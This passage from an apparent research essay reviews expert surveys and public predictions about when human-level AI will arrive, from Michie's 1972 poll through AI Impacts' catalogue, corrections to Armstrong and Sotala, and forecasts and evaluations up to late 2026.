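The form also asked respondents for any milestone after which they would expect HLMI within five years. The report prints 24 replies, including two from people who declined to name one. Nine replies mention an animal, usually as a brain emulation or as a level of intelligence to match: a mouse, a rat, a dog, a crow, a monkey or an ape. Others named a toddler's intelligence, victory in an Oxford Union-style debate, or an AI writing the world's best chess program. One person named an AI that could do AI research at a human level, a milestone so close to HLMI that it would give little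 advance warning.

These replies can be checked sooner than the predicted dates, because each implies that HLMI will arrive within five years of a particular event. One respondent wrote that the milestone was "already passed", since otherwise nobody would have funded such a discussion. If the respondent meant this seriously, the reply implied HLMI by January 2016 and was wrong.

The animal milestones now look like a poor guide to the order of events. Many respondents seem to have expected AI to match a mouse, then a monkey, then a human, but language models learned to write essays and prove theorems without first matching a mouse's abilities. Such a model could reach HLMI without first reaching any of the animal milestones that were supposed to give warning of it.

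Two other respondents' milestones for HLMI within five years have arguably been reached. One respondent would have accepted either passing the Turing test or emulating a primate's brain. Machines passed a five-minute version of the test in experiments released in 2025, which would put HLMI no later than 2030. Another listed several events, any one of which would be enough, including "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If that counts, the respondent's deadline is November 2031, nineteen years before the group's median 50% date.

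Whether it counts is debatable. Alpöge took part in the work, and a top mathematician also chooses which problems are worth solving and explains the answers, whereas this proof came out as 17 million lines of code with no conventional paper. The respondent may also have assumed that a machine this good at mathematics would be about as good at everything else. HLMI also requires common sense and social skills, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not test.

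## How AI Impacts catalogued and compared the surveys

Until the end of 2014, readers comparing these three surveys had to find an article in *Nature*, a paper in a forecasting journal and a technical report from Oxford. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group in Berkeley, collected the surveys and gave each its own web page. Its pages *Bainbridge Survey* (2014) and *Klein AGI Survey* (2014) appeared on 29 December 2014. On 10 January 2015 the group added a summary, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), with a table of 12 surveys. The table lists each survey's year, number of participants, median 10%, 50% and 90% dates, type of participants and response rate, with blanks for missing figures. By January 2024 AI Impacts had extended the table to 20 surveys.

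### The other early surveys

Three of the twelve surveys fall between Michie's poll and AGI-09, and none has a good sample of AI researchers. In 2005 William Bainbridge reported the views of 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Their median date for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085, but few of them worked in AI. Many of the voters at AI@50 in 2006 were probably students, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, and some may have thought that simulating "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness, which could explain some of the "never" votes. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He got 888 answers from people he called friends, and about half of the answers were dates before 2050.

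Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012. Their median 50% date, 2035, is the earliest of the twelve. Kruel asked about AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which could arrive before AI that matches people at everything. His interviewees also included a large share of AGI researchers. Of the 27 whom AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* classifies, ten were AGI researchers and 13 worked elsewhere in AI.

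Robin Hanson, an economist, asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, instead of asking them for a date. The typical answer was between 5% and 10% of the way. At 10% every twenty years, going the whole way would take 200 years. This assumes a steady pace, though only one of the six experts who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. AI Impacts asked researchers similar questions in 2016. Their answers did not seem to imply such long waits, but AI Impacts had not analysed them carefully.

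The remaining four rows come from Müller and Bostrom, who sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Besides the AGI, Greek and most-cited groups, they polled people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy. That group's median 50% date was 2048, eight years later than the AGI group's. The questionnaire also asked how likely it was that machines, once able to do most human professions, would go on to greatly outperform every human in them. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

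### How long each group expected to wait

These surveys span four decades, so the number of years people expected to wait is easier to compare than the dates. Hanson's is missing from this table because he asked for no date:

| Survey | Year | People | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 | 2022 | 50 |
| Bainbridge | 2005 | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50 | 2006 | 123 | after 2056 | more than 50 |
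| Klein | 2007 | 888 | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
| AGI-09 | 2009 | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| FHI Winter Intelligence | 2011 | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
| Kruel | 2011–12 | 37 | 2035 | 23–24 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 2012 | 72 | 2040 | 28 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy conference | 2012 | 43 | 2048 | 36 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association | 2013 | 26 | 2050 | 37 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors | 2013 | 29 | 2050 | 37 |

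Only Bainbridge's technologists and the AI@50 voters expected a longer wait for human-level AI than Michie's respondents did. The AGI-09 figure depends on AI Impacts' decision to count passing the Turing test as human-level AI in that survey. Using the third-grade exam instead would have given 21 years, and using Nobel-quality science would have given 36, close to the Oxford poll's 39.

AI Impacts' table differs from this one in two places. It gives 2056 for AI@50, but the middle voter chose "more than 50 years", so 2056 is only the earliest year the median could be. For the most-cited authors, it gives 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are Müller and Bostrom's figures for all four groups together. That group's medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

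### Were the experts of 1972 too optimistic?

Grace argued in January 2015 that Michie's poll counts against early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Michie's respondents expected to wait fifty years for human-level AI, while most later groups expected thirty to forty, despite having seen decades more research fail to produce it. When Grace wrote, 46 of the 63 recorded answers had not yet turned out wrong.

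The reputation rests mainly on public statements. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a collection of these going back to the 1950s, which two researchers had assembled for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It included 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. AI Impacts cut these to 65 by removing survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other changes described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

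Six of the remaining predictions date from before 1980, and all six were for less than thirty years ahead, the median wait in the collection. If early predictions were no more optimistic than later ones, each would have an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. So the early public predictions look unusually optimistic, but there are very few of them. Even Grace's earlier count was only eleven, after she set aside the entry that duplicated Michie's poll.

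People who volunteer a prediction may differ from people who answer when asked. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. For AGI-09 the gap was seven years. The comparison is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements, but it fits the suggestion in Stuart's post that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those whose predictions get attention.

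Some of the best-known early predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Luke Muehlhauser traced many of them to their sources in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Other predictions were real, including those of the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be doing the most difficult science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994.

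Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973 and concludes that most researchers had become more cautious by the early to mid-1970s. Michie took his poll at the end of that peak, so it provides little evidence of what researchers believed in 1960. Grace accepts that the very first researchers may have been extremely optimistic.

Michie's survey offered no option between twenty and fifty years, but this weakens the argument only a little. If respondents chose the nearest option, those who picked fifty expected to wait at least 35 years, and the group's median must also be at least 35. That minimum is longer than AGI-09's 31 years but shorter than the Oxford poll's 39. Michie's respondents may therefore have been no more pessimistic than later groups, but they were not much more optimistic.

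The undefined target is a bigger problem, because nothing in Michie's article shows how capable a machine the 1972 respondents imagined. Fifty years was an even more pessimistic answer than it looks if they imagined a less capable machine than the Oxford group did, and a less pessimistic one if they imagined a machine that could also run errands through a city.

Grace wrote in 2015, seven years before the median date of 2022. At that point 17 of the 63 answers had proved too early. No machine in 2022 matched an adult's intellectual abilities, so the total is now 37. This does not affect the comparison of waiting times, but it does mean that most of Michie's respondents were too optimistic, even if they were less so than their reputation suggests. The twenty who said fifty years could still turn out to be close, since they would be wrong by only eight years if human-level AI arrived in 2030.

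### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no skill in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Expert predictions were often fifty years apart, and 21 of 62 put its arrival 16 to 25 years ahead. The expert predictions also looked no different from those of non-experts or from 15 predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their data had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data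 were public.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. By 2012, a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive within twenty years had failed, but one that allowed forty years had not. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short ones, however good the forecasters were. If the predictions in the whole collection look just as short, recent forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier ones did, and the similarity to failed predictions doesn't show that recent forecasters were making the same errors.

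The claim that predictions cluster has better support, though mainly outside mainstream AI. In Armstrong's breakdown by group, 54% of predictions from AGI researchers and 47% from futurists were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers.

### Why the surveys are hard to compare

The early surveys asked about different machines. Bainbridge asked about one equivalent to a brain, Klein about one that surpassed human intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom about one that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The abbreviation HLMI also stood for human-level machine intelligence in the Oxford poll but *high-level* machine intelligence in Müller and Bostrom's.

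A later survey shows how much the wording can matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 50% date was 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. That gap is larger than the difference between the shortest and longest waits in the table of early surveys.

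The table also includes answers from Michie, Bainbridge, Klein and AI@50 to questions that asked when human-level AI would arrive without specifying a probability. AI Impacts lists these in a separate column from the 50% dates because the two may not mean the same thing.

Response rates are known for only five of the twelve surveys, and range from 10% to 65%. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found the whole idea confused would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. Two were from most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. There was therefore no sign that people who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to rule it out.

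The most important difference may be who took part. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the MIRI collection's predictions by group. For those made since 2000, the medians were:

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) reported that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. Optimists may be more likely to join the field, or people may underestimate how long their own projects will take. AGI researchers might also know something that others don't, in which case their predictions deserve more weight. Grace thought all three explanations fitted the data about equally well.

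AI Impacts nevertheless judges in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that selection bias makes the pooled predictions too early, probably by decades. Of the surveys the group had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

Other surveys support part of this. AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, by ten years in Müller and Bostrom's polls and by 31 years in Kruel's interviews. The idea that people outside AI expect human-level AI even later has less support, since it rests largely on six predictions. A 2017 survey by Walsh in AI Impacts' table found the opposite. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2039 among 548 non-experts and 2061 among 200 AI experts.

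In a second review, on AI timelines, Muehlhauser set aside every survey in the catalogue except the poll of most-cited authors. He wrote that in the others, most participants were not AI scientists, or most were AGI enthusiasts, or nobody had chosen them by an objective criterion. His standard is sensible, but it leaves only 29 people. AI Impacts also misprinted the date for that poll, so a reader who relied on the poll but took its date from the catalogue would get 2040 instead of 2050.

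### Larger surveys since 2016

AI Impacts later ran its own surveys, which avoided some of these problems by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The first, in 2016, had 352 respondents and a 50% date of 2061, 45 years away. The date was about the same in the 2022 survey. The first analysis, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), put it at 2059, and the later table put it at 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047, 24 years away and less than half the wait in Michie's poll.

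Researchers still compare newer surveys with the early ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal version of the 2023 results, names the surveys of 2009, 2011 and 2012–13 as predecessors. But the 2023 survey's date of 2047 was calculated differently from Oxford's 2050. The Oxford pollsters took the median of people's 50% dates. For the newer surveys, the researchers fit a probability curve to each person's answers, combine the curves and find the year in which the result reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

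Only 15% of the people contacted replied in 2023. Grace, in *FAQ*, argues that the method is stronger than usual for surveys of AI researchers, and notes that a survey 53% larger had a 4% response rate. The comparison is fair, but the views of the other 85% are still unknown.

The date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, possibly because OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. But the 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the shift came from the change in sample rather than from experts changing their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by repeatedly questioning the same AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panelists gave dates for AGI and again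 answered a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

People closer to the leading companies expect AGI much sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2023 did. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that company leaders expect it in two to five years. The article notes that these leaders have an interest in promoting their work but also see the next generation of systems before anyone else.

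The most recent forecasts are earlier still. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder whom Kruel interviewed, puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both are forecasts that people chose to make publicly, and in AI Impacts' comparison such forecasts tended to be earlier than survey answers. They also draw on evidence that nobody had in 2023.

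### Has AI reached human level?

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that no model met the standard the group expects of employees on any task. Graders scored the work by hand against that standard, giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

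This shows that AI has not reached the level defined in AI Impacts' own surveys, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. It also suggests that AI has not met the Oxford definition, "virtually all cognitive tasks", but the evidence is weaker because the tasks came from a single organisation. Whether AI has met Müller and Bostrom's definition is harder to judge, because it requires only the performance of a typical person in most professions, whereas Epoch held the models to the standard of its own research staff.

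Michie's "adult human level" is the hardest to apply because it doesn't specify how to weigh one result against another. In the same month that these models fell short of Epoch's standard, as Williams reported, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had done in more than 160 years.
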